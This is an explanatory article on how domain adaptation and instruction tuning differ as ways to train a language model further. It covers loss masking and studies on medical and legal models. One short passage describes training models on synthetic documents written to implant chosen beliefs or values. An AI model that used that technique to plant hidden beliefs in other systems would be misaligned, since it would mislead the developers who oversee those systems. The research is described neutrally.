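# Domain adaptation and instruction tuning: two ways to control what a language model writes

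## The two kinds of further training

Domain adaptation and instruction tuning are two ways to train a language model further after its general training. In domain adaptation, developers train the model on more plain text, usually from a single field such as medicine or law. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good replies. People usually say that domain adaptation adds knowledge and style, while instruction tuning shapes behavior. This division roughly matches how developers use the two methods, but it does not follow from how the methods work, because the two procedures are almost the same.

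### Continuing text and answering requests

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in some body of text.

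Pretraining does this on a very large general collection. Pak and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, report that a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world because both help with prediction. But it only continues text, even when that text is a question.

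*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a model could continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because lists of requests are ordinary text on web pages. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, might continue with requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, the version trained to follow instructions, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

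The second model works in the same basic way as the first. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to widely used model software, explains that all models of this type continue a sequence of tokens, "whether chat-trained or not". The difference is in the text around the request. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, which is a fixed set of markers. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and usually another ends a message. The model receives the request followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and after instruction tuning the most likely continuation of that sequence is a reply. Without this last marker, some models will continue the user's message instead. The markers are arbitrary, but they have to match the ones used in training. Two chat models built from the same Mistral base model use different markers, and either would perform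 far worse with the other's.

### One loss with a switch

During training, the model runs over existing text, and the software checks how much probability it gave to each token that came next. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and zero for 1. The loss is the total of these penalties, and each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

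For a document of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the pretraining loss, and domain adaptation of a text-generating model uses it unchanged. Only the documents are new.

In instruction tuning there is an instruction with tokens $i_1, \dots, i_m$ and a response with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The standard loss, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write it out, is

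$$L_{\text{IT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_j \mid i_1, \dots, i_m, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

The instruction appears only to the right of the bar. The model conditions on it when predicting the response, but the loss does not count errors in predicting the instruction. Practitioners call this loss masking.

Both formulas are cases of a third one, which runs over every token in the sequence and gives each a weight:

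$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Domain adaptation sets every $w_t$ to 1, while instruction tuning sets $w_t$ to 0 on the instruction and 1 on the response. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the instruction-tuning loss in this form, with a factor of 1 or 0 on each token. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on a pair of Arabic-centred models, describes instruction tuning as the pretraining objective with the prompt's loss masked.

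Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents a trainer that accepts either plain text or prompt-completion pairs. The trainer masks a token by replacing its label with −100, so the loss calculation skips it. For pairs, it masks the prompt by default, but users can change one setting to compute the loss on the full sequence.

### A hospital guideline in both formats

Suppose a hospital guideline contains this paragraph, invented for the purpose:

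> Adults with suspected sepsis should receive intravenous antibiotics within one hour. Take blood cultures before the first dose. Do not delay treatment to wait for results.

Domain adaptation uses the paragraph unchanged, with a marker at the start of the text and another at the end. For instruction tuning, somebody has to turn it into requests and replies. One request might be "How soon should an adult with suspected sepsis receive antibiotics?", with the reply "Give them intravenously within one hour." Another might be "Should I wait for blood culture results before starting treatment?", with the reply "No. Take the cultures first, then give the antibiotics without waiting for results." The chat template makes each pair a single sequence: start marker, user marker, question, assistant marker, reply, end marker.

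Real tokenizers cut text up in their own ways. If each word, punctuation mark and marker counts as one token, the tally is:

| Training example | Tokens without loss | Tokens with loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraph | start marker: 1 | three sentences (29) and end marker (1): **30** |
| Pair about timing | start marker, user marker, question (11), assistant marker: 14 | reply (7) and end marker (1): **8** |
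| Pair about cultures | start marker, user marker, question (11), assistant marker: 14 | reply (16) and end marker (1): **17** |

So the paragraph yields 30 scored predictions from 31 tokens, and the two pairs yield 25 from 53. Without the mask, the pairs would yield 51.

The word "sepsis" counts toward the loss in the paragraph but not in the pairs, where it appears only in a question. Training on the pairs still affects how the model processes the word, because the reply's probability depends on it, but the loss doesn't measure whether the model can produce it. The end marker counts toward the loss in both formats, but in the pairs it comes after a sentence or two of reply, which trains the model to answer briefly and stop.

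Rewriting documents as dialogues also loses material. In *Raw Text is All you Need*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to turn raw documents into multi-turn dialogues for instruction tuning. GPT-4 estimated that the dialogues GPT-3.5 wrote with this method covered about 75% of the content of web pages on artifacts and 41% of the content of science documents. A comparison between documents and dialogues made from them may therefore partly reflect the information the dialogues leave out.

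### Does the mask matter?

The usual argument for masking is that the model should learn to write replies, since users will supply the questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Developers differ on how much to mask. *How Far Can Camels Go?* scored every assistant turn in a conversation, while Pak and Barati Farimani scored only the reply to the last of three questions, leaving the earlier two as context.

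In experiments, the mask has had a modest and uneven effect. Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on seven instruction datasets with the instruction masked and again with it scored. On a dataset of long prompts with short replies, scoring the instruction raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred to an older OpenAI model's from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs, the shares were 33.1% with the mask and 32.9% without. They attribute the benefit of scoring instructions to reduced overfitting. When replies are short or few, the model quickly memorises them, and having to predict the instructions too limits this. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a comparison in which only the mask changed, and the average score was 38.7 with it and 39.4 without.

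In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt and the response separate loss weights instead of only switching the prompt's loss on or off. They trained 525 models across 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The conventional mask never gave the best average score, and full weight on both parts, which they equate with continued pretraining, did so in one of the 15 combinations. Their best weightings beat the conventional loss by 6.55% on average, but some of that gain is luck, because they chose the best of 35 weightings after seeing the benchmark scores and compared it with a single fixed one. None of these experiments tested whether a model learns new facts from instructions that are included in the loss, where the sepsis example suggests masking could matter more.

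### How the methods developed

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) coined the term domain-adaptive pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and further trained a separate copy on text from each of four fields: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. Each field had between 2.1 and 8.1 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the adapted models on eight classification tasks, and scores rose on seven. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 75.4, was in classifying why one computer science paper cites another. The score for classifying news topics stayed at 93.9, and RoBERTa's original training already covered news well. As a control, they adapted the model to the wrong field, which lowered scores on five of the eight tasks, so extra text alone does not explain the gains.

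RoBERTa, however, learns by filling in blanked-out words in the middle of a text, and the tests measured how well it assigned labels. The founding study of domain adaptation therefore provides little direct evidence about what a model will write.

Instruction tuning followed a year later. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written templates for each, and trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture. They called the result FLAN. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when tested without examples on types of task excluded from this training. But it beat its own base model on only three of seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a text. This fits the account above, since instruction tuning has little to fix when the task is already to continue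 a text.

FLAN's instructions were mostly academic exercises. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected prompts that users had actually typed (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Contractors wrote model replies for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce outputs that people would rank highly. Evaluators preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. This result came from the demonstrations and the rankings together, though people often cite it as a success of instruction tuning. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less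 than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is an early version of the view that such training shapes a model's behavior and adds little knowledge.

After that, the stages of training became harder to tell apart. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word "midtraining" to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024 and says that it has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for a stage between pretraining and the final tuning that mixes specialised data with general text, and is typically longer than the tuning and shorter than pretraining. Under this definition, continued pretraining is the limiting case with no general text. The specialised data may be code or mathematics, but it may also include instructions with replies, so a midtraining stage can include both domain adaptation and instruction tuning.

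Developers also stopped relying on existing text. They can now train a model on synthetic documents, which are articles, posts or reports that a language model writes to treat a chosen fact as true or describe a chosen trait. The "domain" in domain adaptation can therefore be a single claim or a rule of conduct. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on such documents often, though not always, implants what they count as genuine beliefs. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, applied the idea to a model's own character. They trained the model on synthetic documents about its specification, a written account of how it should behave, before showing it examples of good behaviour.

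### What else varies between experiments

The two methods differ by definition only in format and masking. Their other differences are customary, and those differences cause most of the trouble when researchers compare results.

One difference is volume. FLAN's instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in its pretraining data. The domain corpora of Gururangan and colleagues were 9 to 33 times as large as FLAN's tuning data. But domain adaptation can also use less text than instruction tuning. Pak and Barati Farimani adapted models to industrial 3D printing with journal articles that came to only 29 million tokens.

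The starting model also varies. The textbook sequence trains a base model on domain text and then instruction-tunes it. Pak and Barati Farimani mostly started from models that were already instruction-tuned. They dropped the base version of their largest model because, even after adaptation, it performed worse than the instruction-tuned version without further training. But training an instruction-tuned model on raw text can weaken its ability to answer prompts. Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers increasingly include instruction data when pretraining base models, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo, an open model whose pretraining data deliberately excluded it.

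Then there is the question of which weights move. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA works with either kind of data, and Pak and Barati Farimani used it at rank 16 for both.

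Two papers on alignment midtraining use very different procedures. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trains the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about compassion, using LoRA at rank 128. It describes the procedure as mechanically the same as synthetic document finetuning, but with a different aim. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trains all the weights of three base models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, mixing synthetic documents one to one with ordinary pretraining text. It then adds a round of general instruction tuning and another on examples of the task being tested. If the two papers found different effects, the reason could be the model, the amount of data, the general text, the later stages or LoRA. Experiments that compare documents with instruction pairs have the same problem, because very few change only the format.

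### Knowledge, style and conduct

A developer may want to control what a model knows, how it writes, or what it does when it gets a request. In the hospital example, the knowledge is that antibiotics should start within an hour, and the style is the guideline's short commands. The model's conduct includes whether it answers a nurse's question, asks about allergies first, or tells the nurse to call a doctor.

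A model can easily have one of these without the others. A base model might complete the guideline's first sentence correctly but respond to the nurse with four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model might answer immediately in good guideline prose but give the wrong number of hours. Testing for one therefore reveals little about the others. Asking a model to finish a sentence measures something closer to knowledge, while giving it a request in the chat template measures both knowledge and conduct.

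Both formats also carry more than one of the three. The pair about timing contains a fact, a terse style and a demonstration of answering, and the loss does not separate them. Some researchers go further and argue that teaching facts and teaching style are the same thing. Documents can also describe conduct without demonstrating it. Li and colleagues report that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed, although the usual division of labour assumes that plain text cannot have this effect.

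## What training on raw domain text gains and loses

Domain adaptation scores a model's prediction of every token in a corpus, so it changes facts, vocabulary, layout and genre together. The loss shows why. If $q(x)$ is the probability of drawing the document $x$ from the corpus, the average loss over the corpus splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

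The entropy of the corpus, $H(q)$, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can therefore lower the loss only by making the model's output more like the corpus. Developers stop well short of a match, often after one or two passes over the text at a low learning rate.

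### How the output shifts

A model trained on thousands of guidelines like the one on sepsis would become more likely to give one hour as the limit for starting antibiotics, but also to write in short commands and put a heading above every few sentences. Training also changes how well a model predicts individual words. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on high-energy physics papers. The model got better at predicting "asymptotic" and "projections" but worse at predicting "specifically" and "complete".

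Users control such a model mainly by writing a beginning that, in the corpus, usually leads to the kind of text they want. "Adults with suspected meningitis should" will probably lead to a recommendation, and a title followed by "Abstract" to a summary of a study. A question leads to an answer only if the model has learned that answers follow questions, and it learns very little about that from guidelines.

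This matters because the loss only measures predictions in contexts that occur in the corpus. Hospital guidelines contain few questions from nurses and no chat templates, so the loss barely measures what the model would write after either. Training still changes those replies because they depend on the same weights, and nothing in the training corrects them if they get worse.

### LLaMA on medicine, finance and law

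The early evidence for domain adaptation came from models that assigned labels. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, asked whether it also worked for models that generate text. They started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 base model, and trained one copy on biomedical abstracts, one on stock news and one on court opinions. They tested each copy in three ways. In prompting, they gave the model a task as text, sometimes with a few solved examples. In fine-tuning, they first trained it on question-answer pairs from the task. In knowledge probing, they checked which of several endings to a statement the model assigned the highest probability.

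| Test | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 44.2 → 41.7 | 58.6 → 57.6 | 34.2 → 35.0 |
| After fine-tuning on the task | 64.2 → 66.5 | 79.9 → 80.9 | 42.0 → 45.4 |
| Knowledge probe | 36.5 → 36.9 | no probe | 45.0 → 45.6 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that raw text gives a model domain knowledge but "drastically hurts" its ability to answer prompts. "Drastically" is too strong, because average prompted scores fell by 2.5 points in biomedicine and 1.0 in finance, and rose in law.

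Some individual results are worse. On PubMedQA, where the prompt contains a passage from a research paper and a question about it, the score fell from 59.6 to 52.6. The model didn't need to remember anything for this task, so the drop suggests some damage to its ability to use a prompt. The larger LLaMA-13B lost 3.9 points on average in biomedicine. In law, the average went up because the model got better at spotting unfair terms of service (65.8 to 72.0), but it got worse at identifying the issue in Supreme Court opinions (28.3 to 25.0 on the main measure).

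For multiple-choice tasks, Cheng and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options instead of having it write an answer. Rambling or continuing with another question could not lower a model's score on these tasks, so their prompting scores may understate the problems a user would notice.

The evidence for new knowledge is also weak. To build the medical probe, Cheng and colleagues took exam questions and removed those that began with words like "What" or "Who" or ended in a question mark, so that the rest read like unfinished statements. The legal probe gave the model a contract clause followed by "The topic is", with four topics to choose from. The gains on these probes were very small, at 0.4 and 0.6 points, and were reported without a margin of error. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the prompted score fell slightly, from 34.5 to 33.5. The fine-tuning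 gains are larger, but familiarity with the genre, rather than new knowledge, could account for some of them, because a model trained on many court opinions may process the next one better.

The gains may be small partly because the models saw little text. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 sequences, each up to 2,048 tokens long, for a total of at most 655 million tokens. That is about 12% of the biomedical corpus and 4% of the legal one.

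### Turning documents into exercises

Cheng and colleagues attributed the drop in prompting performance to the narrow range of patterns in a specialised corpus, so they added exercises to the documents. A program searched each text for patterns it could turn into tasks, without needing a language model to write them. If "Therefore" linked two sentences, the program could make a question about whether the first implies the second. If "However" linked them, it could make an example of contradiction. It used a title as the answer to a request for a summary, and a sentence with several technical terms as the answer to a request for a sentence containing them. It appended these tasks to the original text, about two per document on average.

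They also mixed in general instruction data that had nothing to do with the field. By testing the ingredients separately, they produced the most informative result in the study. These are the average prompting scores for LLaMA-7B:

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
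| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The full recipe gave the best score in every field. In finance it narrowly beat the 62.5 scored by BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch partly on financial text.

But most of the improvement in finance and law came from general instructions, which alone raised the finance score by 3.6 points out of a total gain of 4.8, and the law score by 3.6 out of 4.3. Adding raw court opinions to those instructions lowered the law score. The documents mattered most in biomedicine, where general instructions alone lowered the score and adding text with exercises then raised it by 4.0 points.

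Even in biomedicine, the gain probably wasn't in medical knowledge. The model trained with the full recipe scored 33.1 on licensing exam questions, below both the original model and the one trained on raw text. The gain came from tasks such as deciding whether two patients' questions ask the same thing. So the exercises seem to have repaired and extended the model's ability to do tasks with medical text, which is useful even if the model didn't learn more medicine. Later studies tested more directly whether question-answer data also teaches facts better than documents do.

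### When the model can already answer requests

An instruction-tuned model has more ability to follow instructions, and so more to lose, than LLaMA-7B, which was a base model. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, considered a company that wants its assistant to know the contents of a new internal manual before employees ask about it. They further trained two small instruction-tuned models on plain passages, then asked them questions about those passages. One test used 3,000 news-style articles and the other 50 scientific papers. The scores measure how much of a reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's reply.

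| Training on plain text | Llama-3.2-3B, articles | Llama-3.2-3B, papers | Qwen3-1.7B, articles | Qwen3-1.7B, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.71 | 39.52 | 28.73 | 37.54 |
| All weights | 0.2* | 39.41 | 28.8 | 37.10 |
| LoRA | 37.19 | 39.89 | 29.31 | 37.78 |

The paper's asterisk marks catastrophic forgetting, which means that training wiped out an ability the model had before. With a score of 0.2, the replies can have shared almost no wording with the correct answers. A model that had merely failed to learn the articles would have stayed near 34.71, so this one must have stopped giving usable answers.

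This result shows that training on plain text can destroy a model's ability to answer, but not that it normally does. The same model lost only 0.11 points when trained in the same way on the scientific papers. Qwen gained 0.07 points after training on the articles and lost 0.44 after training on the papers. The articles contained about 160,000 sentences and the papers about 7,000, so more training may have done more damage, but this doesn't explain why Qwen improved after training on the articles. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once and chose learning rates case by case, so they can't rule out a single bad run. LoRA avoided the collapse and gave a small gain in all four cases. Keeping the original weights fixed may have limited the damage, though one run per case is weak evidence for this.

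As a remedy, they turned the passages into requests and replies, much as Cheng and colleagues did, for instance by blanking out a phrase and asking the model to restore it. When all weights were trained on these exercises, Llama scored between 35.47 and 36.83 on the articles, so the collapse did not recur. With LoRA, one type of exercise lowered the score to 28.13, whereas plain text had raised it to 37.19. Using the chat format therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

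*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem in a larger German experiment. The team trained three instruction-tuned models for two passes over 5.1 billion words of German medical web text. The models lost some of their ability to follow instructions, and the team had to blend each one's weights with the original model's to recover part of it.

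The corpus still affected the models' writing after the blending. The two smaller models, with about 7 billion parameters, left out less than before but wrote longer answers, which Doll and colleagues attribute to the wordy text in the corpus. A judge model also found fewer invented facts and fewer overconfident statements in both models' answers. However, the model based on Mistral began to mix languages, while the one based on Qwen did not. The judge found this fault in 207 of the Mistral model's 216 answers, up from 12 before the training.

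### When raw text fails on its own terms

Besides losing something else, a model trained on a domain corpus sometimes does not even get better at predicting that corpus. Öncel and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They trained five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B, each on one narrow domain at a time, such as astrophysics papers or Wikipedia articles on agriculture. They then tested each model on unseen text from the same domain and reported the domains where perplexity had changed most.

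Training on scientific papers always improved the predictions, while training on Wikipedia articles tended to make them worse. In some of these runs, the loss rose even on text the model had seen earlier in the same pass.

The difference correlated with how similar the new text was to the model's original training data. Wikipedia articles resembled that data closely, unlike papers on superconductivity. A plausible explanation, which the experiments don't establish, is that the divergence in the formula above was already small for the Wikipedia text, so there was little left to gain and small disturbances could outweigh any gain. The finding fits the early result that further training on news left RoBERTa's score for classifying news topics unchanged.

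Most of the deterioration came from a few tokens, especially line breaks. Line breaks are so common that they weigh heavily in the average, but they carry no information about agriculture. A model's perplexity can therefore get worse even as it gets better at predicting technical terms. The deterioration is partly a result of how performance is measured, though a user who cares about layout would still notice it. Larger models changed less in either direction.

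Training on raw domain text reliably improves prediction where the field's language is distinctive. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) reports that models specialised in law predicted unseen legal text better than general models did, and that this held as the models grew. The specialised models also reached their best perplexity in fewer training steps. But these results measure only prediction, and a model can get better at predicting legal text without getting better at answering legal questions.

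A good base model may also leave little room for improvement. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that in preliminary experiments its developers struggled to improve medical ability in well-trained base models without losing general ability. This was hardest with models that had been through annealing, a final phase of pretraining in which developers lower the learning rate. They trained their own model from scratch instead. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical models, says that the benefit of continued pretraining depends heavily on the quality of the corpus and how well it fits what the model already knows.

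### From recalling a fact to answering a customer

If overlap with the original training data is the problem, domain adaptation should work best on private documents, which that data is much less likely to include. Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) tested this at Hitachi in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, using only 18.3 million tokens of manuals and release notes for JP1, the company's software for managing IT systems.

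They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large instruction-tuned model, on the documents together with about nine times as much general Japanese text. They then trained it on 12,305 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written from the manuals. They tested it on ten real customer questions that the service desk had found too hard and passed on to experts. The model answered each question ten times, and a judge model checked the answers against lists of points that an expert considered essential. In a trial of 100 answers, the judge model's verdict differed from a human expert's three times.

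The study's main contribution is to divide answering into three steps: recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and composing a full answer. The JP1 manuals, for example, define a "job" and describe a "wait condition". Answering a customer who asks how to control the order of jobs requires combining these facts to conclude that a wait condition will do it.

To find out which step was failing, the researchers did some of the steps for the model. In one condition they put the relevant passages from the manuals in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall them. In another they supplied the correct conclusions, so the model only had to write the answer. If the model succeeds more often when a step is done for it, it could not do that step properly by itself.

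**Recall** improved a great deal. The model got better at answering direct questions about facts in the manuals with each pass over the documents, up to the third. After three passes, it answered the customers' questions from memory as well as the original model did when given the right passages. The question-answer training stayed the same as the number of passes increased, so training on the documents must have contributed to the improvement.

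**Reasoning** did not improve enough. The adapted model succeeded in only 39% of its attempts, and its success rate rose substantially when it was given the conclusions instead of having to infer them. The manuals state facts one by one, so training on them gave the model little practice in combining facts to solve a customer's problem.

The model also remained weak at **composing**, falling short even when it had the correct conclusions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without any of this training, succeeded more than 90% of the time when it had the conclusions, so the shortfall came from the model writing the answer rather than from the questions.

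Reducing the passes over the question-answer pairs from three to one made the model memorise the manuals better but write worse answers from conclusions it was given. Leaving out the general Japanese text had the same two effects. Both changes moved the training closer to pure domain text.

Human experts rated the adapted model more favourably, on a slightly larger set of 20 questions. They judged ten of its answers useful, compared with seven from the original model and eight from GPT-4o. Letting the original model look up passages in the manuals did not increase its number of useful answers. But nine of the adapted model's ten useful answers contained misinformation, and none of the systems produced an answer that an expert would have sent to the customer unchanged. With so few questions, the study by Tsunokake and colleagues provides stronger evidence about where the bottlenecks are than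 about how the systems rank.

### Do adapted models beat general ones?

Companies and universities have released many medical and legal models built this way, usually with favourable benchmark scores. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the exact models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because small changes in prompt format can change the score a lot, and they counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

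Under these rules, most of the advantage disappeared. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.4% of comparisons on medical knowledge questions, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. Without solved examples, they won 9.0% under the same rules, but 74.2% when Jeong and colleagues picked the prompt to suit the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty.

The ten models were trained on different kinds of data. For some, the data included medical questions and conversations, and the makers of two did not disclose what they used. Four were trained on journal articles, two of them also on clinical guidelines, and these four are the closest test of training on raw text. The table counts wins, ties and losses on medical knowledge datasets.

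| Medical model | Built from | Prompted with three examples (13 datasets) | After fine-tuning on the task (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 won, 9 tied, 4 lost | 3 won, 1 tied, 0 lost |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0 won, 3 tied, 10 lost | 3 won, 1 tied, 0 lost |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 won, 1 tied, 12 lost | 3 won, 1 tied, 0 lost |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 won, 7 tied, 0 lost | 2 won, 2 tied, 0 lost |

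These results show the same split that Cheng and colleagues found, but in models from other developers and with proper statistical tests. Three of the four models got worse at answering prompts, yet all four were better starting points for fine-tuning. The exception, BioMistral, started from an instruction-tuned model, so starting from one evidently doesn't always make a model worse at answering prompts. The benefit after fine-tuning was modest, averaging 1.6 percentage points across all the medical models tested this way.

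Many of the medical models' losses came from failing to state an answer in the expected way rather than from being worse at medicine. Jeong and colleagues repeated the tests with software that allowed the models to output only the letter of an option. With three examples, the share of losses on knowledge questions fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while the share of wins barely changed. Such failures would be expected if the training never scored the models' answers to questions.

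The medical models did no better on questions about doctors' clinical notes, where 90.7% of comparisons were tied after fine-tuning. Unlike journal articles, these notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, so a corpus from the right field can still differ in genre from the text a model has to handle. The general models had probably also been trained on many of the same articles, because common pretraining collections include them.

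These models are now old, and newer comparisons give more mixed results. In the German study of 2026, medical text raised the average benchmark score of the Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 49.7 to 56.3, and that of the similar-sized Qwen model from 59.1 to 64.9. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters rose from 71.9 to 73.5, a gain about the size of the statistical error. A judge model comparing replies to medical questions preferred the adapted and blended Qwen model to the original in 66% of cases, though the adapted model's longer answers may have biased the comparison. At 24 billion parameters, the judge preferred the original. Doll and colleagues suspect that their way of blending the weights is partly to blame, so the medical text may not explain the whole result. Still, the pattern suggests that raw text helps most where the general model is weak, as small models probably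 are in German medicine.

*Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical tests, is more encouraging. It compares six recent medical models with their general counterparts and finds gains on most datasets. But these are finished models, and their training may have differed in more than the medical text. For instance, Baichuan-M2 beat the general Qwen 2.5 32B by 0.552 to 0.500, but it reasons at length before answering and the Qwen model does not. The results are good evidence that specialised medical models can be worth building, but much weaker evidence about whether raw text is the way to build them.

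Training on raw text has worked less well in law. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with a Taiwanese chat model based on Llama 3 8B. They trained it on about 107 billion tokens, mostly from Taiwanese and German law, and then tuned it on general and legal instructions. Its accuracy on four-option bar exam questions, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 24.9% to 28.6%. On a harder set of questions from a law journal, it stayed at 33.5%. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 38.8% on both sets without special training in Taiwanese law. Chen and colleagues did not test the same instruction tuning on the Taiwanese model without the raw-text training, so even the small gain may not be due to the raw text.

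General models have also improved so quickly that a specialised model can soon fall behind. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model built on Baichuan1-7B, a general model from 2023. Its developers trained it on 200 GB of text, 20% of it legal and the rest general to preserve its other abilities. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it on a benchmark of real Chinese court cases, where its average score was 0.37. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 0.64 without any legal training from them. The two come from different base models, so the gap does not show that legal text was useless to LuWen, but the newer general model was still the much better choice on this benchmark.

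Hu and colleagues then raised Qwen3-8B's score on the same benchmark to 0.77 by training it further on legal questions and answers rather than raw text. They took the questions and answers from court documents, had another model write out the reasoning that connects them, and trained on 2.73 million of the resulting examples.

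## How instruction tuning makes a model answer requests

Training on raw text does little to make a model answer questions, because very little of the loss comes from text that follows a question. Instruction tuning computes the loss on the replies to requests, so it makes a reply more likely after a request and makes other text a base model might write there, such as a second question or the rest of a web page, less likely.

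### A thousand pairs

Instruction tuning can work with far fewer examples than FLAN or InstructGPT used. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used only 1,000 prompt-and-reply pairs, about 750,000 tokens, to turn the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA into an assistant. Three quarters of the pairs were answers from Stack Exchange, how-to articles from wikiHow, and stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. The team wrote another 200 replies themselves and took 50 pairs from an existing dataset.

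"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a training set of 1,000 pairs of requests and replies, chosen so that the requests vary but the replies share one style. The Stack Exchange answers in the set are all well rated, run from 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and avoid the first person and references to other answers. Where a wikiHow article began with "This article", the set has "The following answer" instead.

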